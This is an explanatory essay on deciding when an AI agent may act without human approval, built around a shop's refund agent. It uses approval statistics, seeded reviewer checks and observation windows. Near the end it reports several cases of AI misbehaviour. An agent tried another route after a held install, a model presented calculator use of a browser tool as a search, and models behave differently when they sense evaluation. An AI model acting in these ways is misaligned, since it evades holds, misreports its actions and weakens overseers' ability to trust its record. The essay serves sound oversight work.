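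Users can also stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

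Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the difference may arise because people who disliked the agent stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, and so aren't counted among the experienced users.

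These habits make an approval record harder to interpret. In a session with full automatic approval, no person approves or rejects any action. If the log marks these actions as approved, the approval rate will rise as people stop checking. If the log leaves them out, the rate covers only the sessions users chose to check, which may well be the riskier ones. The shop would have the same problem if it let reviewers switch on automatic approval when the queue got long. It should record whether a person or a setting approved each refund, and calculate the intervention rate only from decisions that a person made.

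Some of the increase in interruptions, from 5% to 9%, may be corrections that the same users would once have made at the approval prompt, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become almost twice as bad. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic had Claude classify, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

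A second measure can help explain a fall in interventions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the fall, because Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. The improvement may be partly due to the staff, who had four more months of practice at giving instructions.

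### A seeded check

The shop can measure its reviewers directly with a seeded check, in which it mixes deliberately faulty proposals into the review queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Software blocks these proposals from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of test for banks and other financial firms that use agents.

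Anthropic ran a large study to compare people with auto mode. It hired 1,053 testers, who understood it to be a coding study, to work in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

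The 13.6% may be too pessimistic for ordinary users, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But real mistakes are often harder to spot than a plainly dangerous command. The drop in longer sessions matters more for the shop. If its reviewers tire in a similar way, their afternoon approvals are weaker evidence than their morning ones, and the shop should spread its seeded proposals across the day.

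Suppose the shop adds 40 faulty refund proposals to the queue over 25 working days, one or two a day. Each has an invented customer and order, so no real customer receives a puzzling email. The payment software detects a hidden label on these proposals and blocks payment, and the shop tests this block before adding any of them. The shop also leaves the 40 out of the baseline because they would make the agent look worse than it is.

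The reviewers catch 30 of the 40. Their sensitivity, the share of faulty proposals they catch, is therefore 75%. If they catch the agent's real faults at the same rate, their 50 interventions represent three quarters of those faults:

fault rate = intervention rate ÷ sensitivity = 4.9% ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.5%

On this estimate about 67 of the 1,030 proposals were faulty, and about 17 of them got past the reviewers.

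Forty seeded proposals give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 60% to 86%, which implies a fault rate between 5.7% and 8.1%. That range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in the 50 interventions. To halve the width of the sensitivity interval, the shop would need about four times as many seeded proposals, and its reviewers would have to spend time on all of them.

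Repeating the check helps to explain a change in how often reviewers step in. Suppose that in the next 25 days they step in on only 30 of 1,030 refund proposals. If they again catch 30 of 40 seeded faults, the estimate falls to 40 faulty proposals (3.9%), and the agent has probably improved. If they catch only 18 of 40, their sensitivity is 45% and the estimate is still 67 faulty proposals, so the agent is no better and the reviewers are missing more.

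### What the correction assumes

The calculation depends mainly on the seeded faults being as hard to spot as real ones. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that its classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a company, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Artificiality may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contain different kinds of action and the real one is small. But anyone who tested the classifier only on the artificial cases would have overestimated it.

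The reviewers' sensitivity also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose 20 of the shop's seeded proposals had a wrong amount and 20 were second claims for orders already refunded, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the order history. Reviewers caught 19 of the wrong amounts and 11 of the second claims, or 75% overall. If four fifths of the agent's real faults are second claims, the reviewers' sensitivity to real faults is 63% and the fault rate is 7.7%.

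The shop can build the check from old mistakes by disguising some of the proposals that reviewers rejected and some of the refunds that it later reversed. Rejected proposals alone would make the check too easy, because reviewers have already caught them all, and reversed refunds alone would make it too hard, because reviewers missed them all. The shop will also have to invent some faults, because neither group contains the kinds that nobody has ever noticed.

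The shop's records suggest that 75% is somewhat high. The estimate implies that 17 faulty proposals got through, but the shop has already reversed 20 refunds. If careful reviewers could have spotted all 20 errors, the shop's reviewers caught at most 50 of 70 faults, or 71%. If a random recheck of the other refunds indicated another 20 visible errors, the sensitivity would be closer to 56% and the fault rate 8.7%. These figures are still within or close to the range expected from chance with 40 seeded proposals.

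The correction also assumes that every intervention was justified. Suppose 10 of the 50 were unnecessary, because a fussy reviewer had rewritten perfectly good messages. Then reviewers caught only 40 real faults, and the estimate falls to 53 faulty proposals (5.2%). In general, if reviewers catch a share *s* of faulty proposals and needlessly step in on a share *w* of sound ones, the intervention rate *i* and the fault rate *f* are related as follows:

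*i* = *s f* + *w* (1 − *f*), and so *f* = (*i* − *w*) ÷ (*s* − *w*)

With *w* at 1%, the formula gives the same 5.2%. A second person can read all 50 interventions in an afternoon and judge which were necessary, so the shop doesn't have to guess *w*.

### Measuring the reviewers' engagement

Seeded checks take work to prepare, but an operator can collect other signs of reviewers' attention automatically. Hsu and colleagues propose looking at how long reviewers take to approve and how often they edit or reject. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose recording decision time, rejection rate and how often the reviewer opens the evidence panel, separately for each reviewer and type of task. The reviewers in that paper judge changes to an agent's procedures rather than individual actions, but the same measures would work for refunds. Weber and Taneja would treat review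 as degraded if people approve in seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months.

Hsu and colleagues use these signs when assigning an agent's autonomy level. In their scheme, an agent belongs at the level where a person approves every important action only if the log shows real review, with people taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting. If people approve everything by reflex, the agent belongs one level higher, whatever the software settings require. At that level, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. This seems right, because an agent whose reviewers click "approve" without reading already has more autonomy in practice, though nobody decided to give it more.

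Each sign is ambiguous alone. Decision time is the most ambiguous because it may include waiting. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as reviewers approved more and commented less. They suggest that requests waited longer in a queue, not that people read more slowly. The shop should measure from when a reviewer opens the proposal. Even then, five seconds may be long enough to assess a photograph of a mug in six pieces, and a ten-minute review may include a break.

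A rejection rate depends on both the agent and the reviewer, but an absence of rejections can still be informative. Reviewers rejected 2.9% of refund proposals, so a reviewer who handled a third of them would be expected to reject about ten in 25 days. If this reviewer rejected none while colleagues kept rejecting proposals at their usual rate, chance would be a very poor explanation. A reviewer who saw only 20 proposals would most likely reject none.

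Knowing whether a reviewer opened the evidence is useful mainly when they didn't. A reviewer who never opened the order history can't have checked it for an earlier refund, but one who opened it may not have read it.

The main objection to these measurements is that people review differently when they know they are being measured. Reviewers can leave proposals open on the screen if the shop praises long decision times. They can also reject a few sound refunds if it disapproves of low rejection rates, which annoys customers and makes the agent look worse. Seeded proposals may make reviewers more alert than usual, so the shop would overestimate how well they catch bad proposals in other months.

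The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and 86% of them still approved the dangerous command. Evidently, people who know they are being evaluated don't always pay attention. But the experiment doesn't show how people behave once they know to look for planted faults.

The shop can reduce the problem by running seeded checks all the time at a low rate. Any extra alertness is welcome, and it will then be part of the normal conditions in which the shop collects its baseline. The shop should tell reviewers that the checks exist but not which proposals are seeded, and keep the results out of decisions about pay. Reviewers may still learn to recognise seeded proposals by a quirk, such as invented customers who never make spelling mistakes. If reviewers catch more and more seeded faults while the shop's monthly recheck of random refunds finds as many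 real errors as before, they have probably learned to spot the seeds.

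## How long an agent should be observed before the decision

The shop has 25 working days of records and some idea of how many faults its reviewers miss. It still has to decide whether this is enough evidence to let the agent pay refunds by itself. For that it needs an observation window, which is the minimum number of actions and the minimum length of time it must observe before deciding.

A retailer that sets only a minimum number of cases could decide too quickly. If the minimum were 300 refunds, an agent that handled 4,000 a day would reach it in the first hour of a Monday. Those 300 might all concern one weekend's deliveries, and no customer would have had time to report a mistake.

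If the shop sets only a minimum time, it could see too few cases to judge the agent. The agent proposes only about eight address changes a day, so a five-day trial would contain about 40. An agent that got 5% of them wrong would still have about a 13% chance of finishing the trial without an error.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose none of the shop's 1,000 refunds went to the wrong customer. The shop can work out how common that mistake could be, but it can't conclude that the mistake never happens.

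Call the true failure rate *e*, and assume that the refunds are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't make a failure on another more likely. The chance that one refund is fine is 1 − *e*, and the chance that *N* refunds in a row are fine is (1 − *e*)^*N*. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 refunds without a failure, a 13% chance of completing 200 and slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 299. A run of 299 faultless refunds therefore excludes a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In general, the run must be long enough that

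(1 − *e*)^*N* ≤ 0.05, and so *N* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *e*)

The shop would need 2,995 faultless refunds to exclude an error rate of 0.1%. At 40 refunds a day, 299 take about 7.5 working days and 2,995 take about 75.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts *N* at roughly 3 ÷ *e*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *e*) is about −*e* when *e* is small. Equally, *N* faultless actions exclude failure rates above roughly 3 ÷ *N*, so the shop's 1,000 refunds exclude rates above about 0.3%. The agent would handle 10,000 refunds in a year of 250 working days, so its clean record is still compatible with about 30 payments to the wrong customer next year.

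The 95% means that if the shop tested many agents whose true failure rate was 1%, about one in twenty would complete 299 refunds without a failure, and the shop would wrongly clear them.

### Records that contain failures

The shop has already reversed 20 refunds, so it can't apply the clean-run formula to its reversal rate. It can instead calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The table shows the interval for three records with the same observed rate of 2%.

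| Reversals | Working days at 40 a day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 250 | 6 | 0.9% to 4.6% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 25 | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 80 of 4,000 | 100 | 1.6% to 2.5% |

If the shop will accept a reversal rate of up to 3%, its current record is borderline, because the interval just includes 3%. The clean-run formula gives only an upper limit, and the equivalent limit for 20 reversals in 1,000 is about 2.9%, which would pass. The shop should choose between the two calculations before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to pick the one that allows the promotion.

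The shop should also set the length of the run beforehand, for the same reason. A run of 473 actions with one failure rules out a failure rate of 1% as firmly as a run of 299 with none, so an agent can fail once and still pass. But suppose the shop plans on 299 actions and extends the run to 473 only if it sees a failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

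### Enough data to notice a change

A baseline also has to be large enough to compare with later behaviour. Jarmak advises a team to decide first how large a change would reverse its decision, such as the smallest increase in failures that would make the wider autonomy unacceptable. The team can then calculate how many actions it needs to observe to detect that change.

Suppose the shop would withdraw the promotion if reversals doubled from 2% to 4%. It wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting apparent improvements as well as deteriorations (a two-sided 5% test). If the rate really has doubled, it wants an 80% chance of noticing (80% power). These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each period:

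*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The shop therefore needs about 1,140 refunds before the promotion and the same number after it, which means nearly 29 working days for each. With 1,000 in each period, it would have about a 75% chance of noticing the doubling, so its existing record is only slightly too small.

The number of refunds needed depends heavily on the size of the change. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 refunds in each period, or 19 weeks, while detecting a rise from 2% to 6% would take only about 375. Even a doubling is hard to detect when the fault is rare. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the shop would need about 23,500 refunds in each period, and each period would last more than two years.

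### What lengthens the window

**Weekly and monthly cycles.** It is better to observe whole weeks, because customers who write at the weekend reach the agent on Monday and may have different complaints from those who write on a Thursday. A window of 7.5 working days starting on a Monday would contain two Mondays but only one Friday. The shop's 25 days contain five of each weekday but perhaps only one end of the month. If refunds rose sharply in that week, the shop would need to see at least one more month-end to tell whether this happens every month. It can't reasonably wait a year to observe a second Christmas, but it could require approval again in December, when its baseline is least likely to apply.

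**Late reversals.** Some customers take up to two weeks to report a wrong refund. If reports arrive evenly over that time and the shop counts reversals at the end of day 25, it will have heard about only 16 of the 20, and the reversal rate will appear to be 1.6% instead of 2%. Recent weeks will also look better than earlier ones. The shop should therefore wait another ten working days before it calculates the rate. This wait would be the same even if the agent worked ten times as fast and the rest of the window were shorter.

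**Correlated actions.** The formulas above treat every refund as independent evidence, but refunds can share a cause. If a courier damages a whole van of parcels and the agent misreads the courier's report, it may get every refund wrong in the same way. Those errors are one mistake repeated many times. Similarly, a hundred correct refunds for the same van are weaker evidence of good judgment than a hundred unrelated ones.

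The usual correction uses the number of actions per case, *m*, and the correlation between their outcomes, *r*. The correlation is 0 if one refund's outcome is no guide to another's in the same case, and 1 if all the refunds in a case are right or wrong together:

effective number = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) *r*)

With ten refunds per case and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 1,000 refunds give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The interval around the 2% reversal rate widens to about 0.9% to 4.5%. Excluding a 1% failure rate takes roughly 1,100 faultless refunds instead of 299.

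Most of the shop's cases probably involve one or two refunds, so it should lose much less information than that. With two refunds per case and the same correlation, 1,000 refunds would give as much information as about 770 independent ones. The shop can estimate the loss if it gives every refund a case number. If its 20 reversals came from 19 cases, the loss is small, but if they came from four, it has in effect seen only four failures and should be much less certain of its 2% reversal rate.

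For the refund agent, these requirements add up to about eight weeks. The shop needs six full weeks, after rounding up, to collect 1,140 refunds, and then two weeks for late reversals. If its refunds came in cases of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the total would be about 23 weeks.

### The rule of ten clean approvals

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines the common practice of giving an agent more autonomy after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten faultless trials exclude only failure rates above about 26%, so they can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 26% is an upper limit, and the chance of a failure on the eleventh action would be about 8% if every failure rate was equally plausible to begin with.

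Taneja and Weber propose that each operator choose a tolerable failure rate for each category of action and use the clean-run formula to find how many approvals in a row to require. They group the actions of agents that work on software as follows.

| Tolerated failure rate | Examples | Clean approvals in a row | Average reviews needed if the agent fails at exactly this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Writing documentation and tests | 29 | 202 |
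| 5% | Ordinary system commands | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Changes to business logic | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None (an illustration) | 598 | 3,807 |
| 0% | Deployments, access to credentials, destructive commands | Never enough | – |

The last column is larger because a rejection resets the count to zero. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its actions, it needs on average (1 − *p*^*N*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) *p*^*N*) reviews to get *N* clean ones in a row. Taneja and Weber present this as the human effort needed for promotion, and they concede that it is reasonable only for frequent actions with minor consequences.

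The column also shows a weakness in their rule. The 95% confidence applies to one run of a fixed length, but an agent whose count resets can keep trying until it succeeds. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually get 59 clean approvals in a row, after an average of 392 reviews. The operator will then promote an agent with the failure rate that the 59 approvals were supposed to rule out.

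The problem is much worse when the rule requires ten approvals in a row. An agent that fails a quarter of the time needs 67 reviews on average, which would take the shop less than two days. The shop's own agent, with its intervention rate of 4.9%, would need about 13 and would probably be promoted on the first day. An operator can avoid this by judging the agent on every action in a window of fixed length and counting its failures, instead of starting over after each one.

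Taneja and Weber also warn that each category has its own 5% chance of error, so across 100 categories an operator should expect to promote about five wrongly. This is the worst case, in which every agent fails at exactly the rate the operator wants to exclude. If most agents fail much less often, there will be far fewer mistakes.

Both researchers work for Pheo, which sells the software they evaluate. They admit that the software doesn't yet use their table. Its default is still ten clean approvals for every category that can earn promotion.

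### The 95% threshold

In *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*, Bala Priya C (2026) considers an agent ready for more autonomy when people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, and in need of improvement when they approve about 70% and make frequent edits. Jarmak traced the 95% figure to this article and found no measurement to support it.

Even five weeks of data don't settle whether the true unmodified approval rate of the shop's agent is above the threshold. The observed rate is above it, at 95.1% (980 of 1,030), but the 95% interval runs from 93.7% to 96.3%.

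Smaller samples are far less informative. As Jarmak points out, nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 both give 90%, but the second estimate is much more precise. The interval is about 60% to 98% for the first and 83% to 94% for the second. An agent with a true rate of 90% has a 39% chance of getting at least 19 of its first 20 proposals through unchanged. If the shop promoted the agent as soon as its running percentage reached 95%, it would often promote one whose true rate was lower.

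A single threshold also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, and a larger sample would not fix that. A 95% threshold may be stricter than necessary if the remaining 5% are clumsy sentences in internal documents, but if they are refunds of the wrong amount, the shop will make two such mistakes a day. Reaching the threshold is a useful prompt to start considering a promotion, but it isn't a good reason to grant one.

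### A rule that requires improvement

The same two researchers describe a different approach in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026). They divide an agent's outputs in one category into consecutive windows of equal size and calculate the share that a person had to correct in each. The agent can be promoted only if its current correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and does not exceed a fixed threshold. If the operator has a reliable automatic scorer, enough outputs in the current window must also reach an acceptable score. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the system must record the authorisation.

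The final requirement is sensible, since a person can consider things that the correction rate doesn't measure. The rule also requires at least four windows of observation, which gives some protection against a single lucky week. But Weber and Taneja don't specify the window size or the correction threshold, so an operator would have to work both out before using the rule.

The requirement to improve is harder to defend. An agent that needed no corrections in any window could never qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero. A good but steady agent would qualify mostly by luck. If the shop used windows of 200 proposals and its agent's true intervention rate stayed at 4.9%, the latest window would have a lower rate than the window three before it about 45% of the time. The level of the intervention rate matters more than its trend for deciding whether an agent is good enough, though improvement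 is useful evidence that the agent is still learning, and perhaps that the operator should wait until it stops improving.

### Wikipedia's trials for bots

Wikipedia faced similar decisions before today's AI agents existed, because volunteers run bots (automated programs) that edit its articles. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, each task needs approval from a group of experienced users. The group usually allows a short trial first and chooses its length for that task. The bot's operator must review the trial edits and repair any mistakes. If problems arise, the group can extend the trial until the community is confident that the bot works.

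Wikipedia's bot policy doesn't set a single trial length for all bots, in edits or days. In February 2024, for example, a member of the Bot Approvals Group gave one bot a 30-day trial and asked for a report afterwards (*Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot*). A 30-day trial covers several weekly cycles but doesn't guarantee a minimum number of edits.

Some of the policy's other rules would suit the shop. Bots on trial must work slowly enough for people to review their edits. Simple, uncontroversial tasks can skip the trial, which leaves reviewers more time for the others. A completely new task usually needs a separate request, just as the shop needs a separate record for address changes.

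The policy also generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because nobody can foresee all the cases in which the bot would be wrong. It allows an exception if the operator can show that the bot will make no wrong edits, or if the community agrees to let it run unsupervised. For the second exception, the policy gives the example of a bot that removes vandalism and has an error rate the community accepts. This is close to what Taneja and Weber recommend, because the people affected decide how many mistakes to tolerate.

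Such trials carry less risk on Wikipedia because an editor can usually undo a bad edit by restoring a past version of the article. An operator whose agent sends money or deletes files should be more cautious about copying a short trial based on judgment.

### If the model changes before the window ends

Long observation windows may be impractical because the agent may change before they end. Jarmak notes that any change to an agent's configuration reopens the question of whether it should have more autonomy. If the shop's supplier replaced the model every month, the shop could observe about 840 refunds with each version. Even if all of them were handled correctly, the shop could rule out only failure rates above about 0.36%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take 75 working days, and each version would be replaced before then.

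When something changes, the shop may still be able to use some of its earlier evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. The shop's figures for May remain an accurate account of the agent in May, but whether they support its autonomy in June depends on what has changed since. Under Shajari's proposal, the operator lists what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change triggers a review of only the evidence it could affect. The agent neither keeps nor loses its authority automatically after a relevant change.

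This is a reasonable principle, though the shop may struggle to say what depends on what. If it instructs the agent to write warmer messages, it might assume that only customer satisfaction could change and overlook that the agent may also approve weaker claims. Shajari tested the proposal in a simulated trading system, where a dependency such as an assumption about market volatility is easier to state. The tests show that the software can withdraw authority as designed, but not that operators will identify the right dependencies.

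Wikipedia's bot policy is similar but simpler. Operators can usually make small changes to an approved bot without a new request, but should discuss larger ones first. Bots with administrator powers need close monitoring after code updates because they can do more damage.

To reduce the problem, the shop can ask its supplier to keep the current version available until the window ends, and avoid changing its own instructions and tools in the meantime. When a new version arrives, the shop can run it on the customer requests behind the 1,030 old proposals without issuing any payments. If the two versions make the same decision in 1,000 cases, reviewers can concentrate on the other 30. This takes far less reading than a new baseline and would show whether the model had become noticeably more generous, but it wouldn't show how the new version handles requests unlike those in the old record.

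If the shop still can't finish an observation window between changes, it should set a tolerance that the available data can support. A shop that can exclude only rates above 0.36% may find that acceptable for refunds of less than $50. If it doesn't, it should keep requiring approval, because frequent changes make the agent's behaviour less certain.

### Failures too rare to observe

Rare, severe failures are a bigger problem. The shop would need about 30,000 refunds without a failure, or three years' work, to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Jarmak accepts that, as a result, an operator's own record can never justify wider autonomy for some categories, even if every observed outcome has been good.

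A low failure rate per action can still mean many failures over a year, so the problem is easy to underestimate. In Taneja and Weber's example, an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would be expected to fail five times in 1,000 actions and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. They recommend first deciding how many failures would be tolerable over a period, then working back to the rate.

Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds a year and would tolerate, on average, at most one payment to the wrong customer in that time. By the rule of three, to justify one year of autonomy it would need to observe 30,000 refunds without such an error, which would take three years. To keep the chance of any such error during that year to 5%, it would need about 584,000 error-free refunds, which would take 58 years.

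Shops can get more data by sharing records. A hundred similar shops using the same agent would together complete 30,000 refunds in less than eight working days. But each shop has its own policy, tools and customers, and a fault in one shop's order system wouldn't appear in the other 99 shops' records.

The shop can also stage the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose about one refund request in 1,000 comes from a customer who shares a name with another customer, and this is when the agent might pay the wrong person. The shop could create 299 such requests and block the payments. If the agent handled them all correctly, the test would exclude a failure rate above 1% in that situation, and therefore above about one in 100,000 refunds overall. Excluding the same overall rate by ordinary observation would take 30 years.

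This is a large saving, and an operator considering a promotion should test the dangerous cases it knows about. But the calculation covers only those cases, and it depends on whether the invented requests resemble real ones and whether the agent treats them the same way. It gives no protection against failures nobody has imagined, which may be the ones that most need a person's attention.

### Actions that should always need approval

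The remaining response is to require human approval permanently for some categories of action. Taneja and Weber's software does this for 13 of its 33 types of action, including changing who has access to a system and deleting a code repository. They argue that a clean record can't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Priya C's similar list includes changes to a live database and anything that could lose data. It also includes all actions during a major incident, even those the agent could normally take alone, because a mistake would do more harm while the system was already failing. Microsoft's training page *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends considering how reversible an action is, how much it could affect and which regulations apply. If a regulation requires a person to decide, the agent can't be given that decision, however good its record is.

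Deciding when an agent may act alone is partly a matter of judgment. In an earlier draft of their table, Taneja and Weber allowed agents to deploy alone after 598 clean approvals. They corrected it because their software never allows this, not because new data showed that 598 was too few. An operator with good backups and a quick way to restore the previous version could reasonably disagree with that restriction.

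Requiring approval permanently takes people's time, but it may take less than it seems. Taneja and Weber had an agent try to install software by following 53 sets of published instructions, and their system stopped it 170 times, either for review or because the action was forbidden. Of these stops, 145 involved ordinary system commands, which an agent could eventually earn permission to run. With that permission, there would have been 25 stops, or about one for every two installations. The experiment used one model on one kind of task, so the proportion could be very different elsewhere. But it suggests that an operator can keep requiring approval for the most dangerous actions without asking people to approve everything.

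A smaller queue may also help reviewers make better decisions, because people tend to pay less attention after dozens of routine prompts. But permanently requiring approval does not give complete protection, because reviewers miss some of the faulty proposals they see. If an action could ruin the business, it would be safer to deny the agent access altogether.

Sometimes an operator can change the action so that it no longer needs permanent approval. A wrong delivery address can be corrected until the van leaves. If the shop messaged each customer to confirm the new address and held the parcel until the next day, many customers would notice a mistake in time to fix it. The shop could then measure how often customers caught mistakes, and start building a record on address changes that might one day justify a promotion.

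## Whether behaviour under supervision predicts behaviour without it

Even a long record with few faults describes an agent that worked under review. For 25 days, a person at the shop could stop any refund before the money left. To conclude that the agent will do equally well alone, the shop has to accept four premises:

1. The record counts the errors that reviewers removed.
2. The agent will get the same kind of work after the promotion as before it.
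3. The agent will act the same way when nobody approves its steps.
4. Performance on single actions predicts performance on long sequences of actions.

### The errors that reviewers removed

The shop's 2% reversal rate covers only the errors that got past the reviewers. Taneja and Weber admit that promotion rules based on clean approvals, including their own, have this problem. A person approved every action these rules count, so the rules bound the failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the failure rate without review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to estimate that rate from the approval record alone.

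The shop can close part of it, because it also recorded what reviewers stopped.

| Known faults in 25 working days | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposals that reviewers rejected | 30 |
| Proposals that reviewers edited | 20 |
| Refunds that the shop reversed after payment | 20 |
| Total | 70 of 1,030 (6.8%) |

Without reviewers, the agent would also have paid the 30 proposals they rejected, so the total is out of 1,030 proposals, not 1,000 refunds. Up to 70 of those 1,030 payments would have been wrong, three and a half times the number the shop had to reverse.

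This calculation assumes that every intervention was justified. If ten of the edits were unnecessary, the total falls to 60, or 5.8%. It also assumes that no edited refund was later reversed. If a reviewer corrected an amount and the shop later found the correction was wrong too, the table counts one faulty proposal twice. If reviewers had edited all 20 reversed refunds, there were only 50 faulty proposals (4.9%). Errors that neither reviewers nor customers noticed would raise the figure.

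The 6.8% is an estimate of the share of refunds that would be faulty, and the shop should expect its reversal rate to stay below that. Few customers complain about receiving too much, so some of the 50 faults that reviewers now stop would never come to light. If half of them came to light, the shop would reverse 45 refunds out of 1,030, or 4.4%. A manager who compared this with the old 2% would conclude that the agent had got much worse, although it had not changed.

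The shop should therefore write down, before the promotion, that it expects a reversal rate between about 2% and 6.8%. A rate well above that range would suggest that something besides the loss of the reviewers had changed. A rate inside the range would be hard to interpret, and the shop would need to recheck a random sample of refunds to find out how many were faulty.

### Whether the work stays the same

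An operator that trusts its agent more will probably give it harder work. The shop's staff now handle disputed claims themselves, such as when a customer insists that a parcel never came but the courier has a signature. Once the agent pays refunds alone, the staff will be tempted to send it disputed claims too. Customers may also learn that refunds arrive within a minute and start asking for more of them.

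Suppose that after the promotion a quarter of the agent's refund requests are disputes of this kind, and that it gets 15% of them wrong. If it handles the rest as well as before, its overall fault rate is

0.75 × 6.8% + 0.25 × 15% ≈ 8.9%

If volume also doubles to 80 proposals a day, the agent will make about seven faulty payments a day. The shop currently reverses fewer than one a day. None of this increase would come from a change in how the agent treats any particular request.

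There is some evidence on how well past work predicts later behaviour, though it concerns chat models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how common various kinds of misbehaviour will be after a new model's release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts each kind of misbehaviour in the new answers. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

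The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), compares these forecasts with a much simpler one, that nothing will change. For the release of GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the simple forecast for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and was no better overall. But it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An old record is therefore a good guide to behaviours that stay the same, but an operator can't tell from it which ones will.

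Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by changes in what users asked from errors caused by differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Their worst forecast was for how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors, including this one, came from differences in the environment. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

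The shop still can't ignore changes in its requests. In these studies the model changed but nobody removed a reviewer, so people had no reason to hand over work they had previously kept. The result does suggest that the shop should watch for small software changes. If the payment tool used to return "awaiting approval" and now returns "paid", the agent's environment has changed.

### Whether the agent acts the same way without approval

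The approval step affects the agent's later behaviour as well as the proposal under review. If the agent can see that a reviewer has rejected a refund, it may handle the next one differently. Once it can act without approval, it will lose this feedback and may repeat a mistake that a reviewer would have corrected the first time.

Supervision can also provoke behaviour that would not otherwise occur. In one of Taneja and Weber's trials, an agent made an ordinary attempt to install a program, and the system held it until a person could review it. The agent then tried to get the same program another way, which the system blocked as too dangerous. If the first attempt had gone through, the agent would have had no reason to make the second. A supervised record can therefore make an agent look worse, as well as better, than it would be unsupervised.

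An agent may behave well because it recognises that somebody is watching. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether models recognise that they are being tested. They call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention being tested often behave more safely, so a good test result may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

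A baseline made from real work should be less affected by this problem than a test is. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and evaluations, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of the material in traditional tests. The mug shop's messages come from real customers, so the agent has few clues that anything is artificial. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised a test during the task.

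An operator can't rely on an agent to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score for each model was above 0.7. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts. The internal signal is only suggestive, because the test prompts and conversations also differ in subject and style, but it is a good reason not to treat silence as proof that a model hasn't noticed a test.

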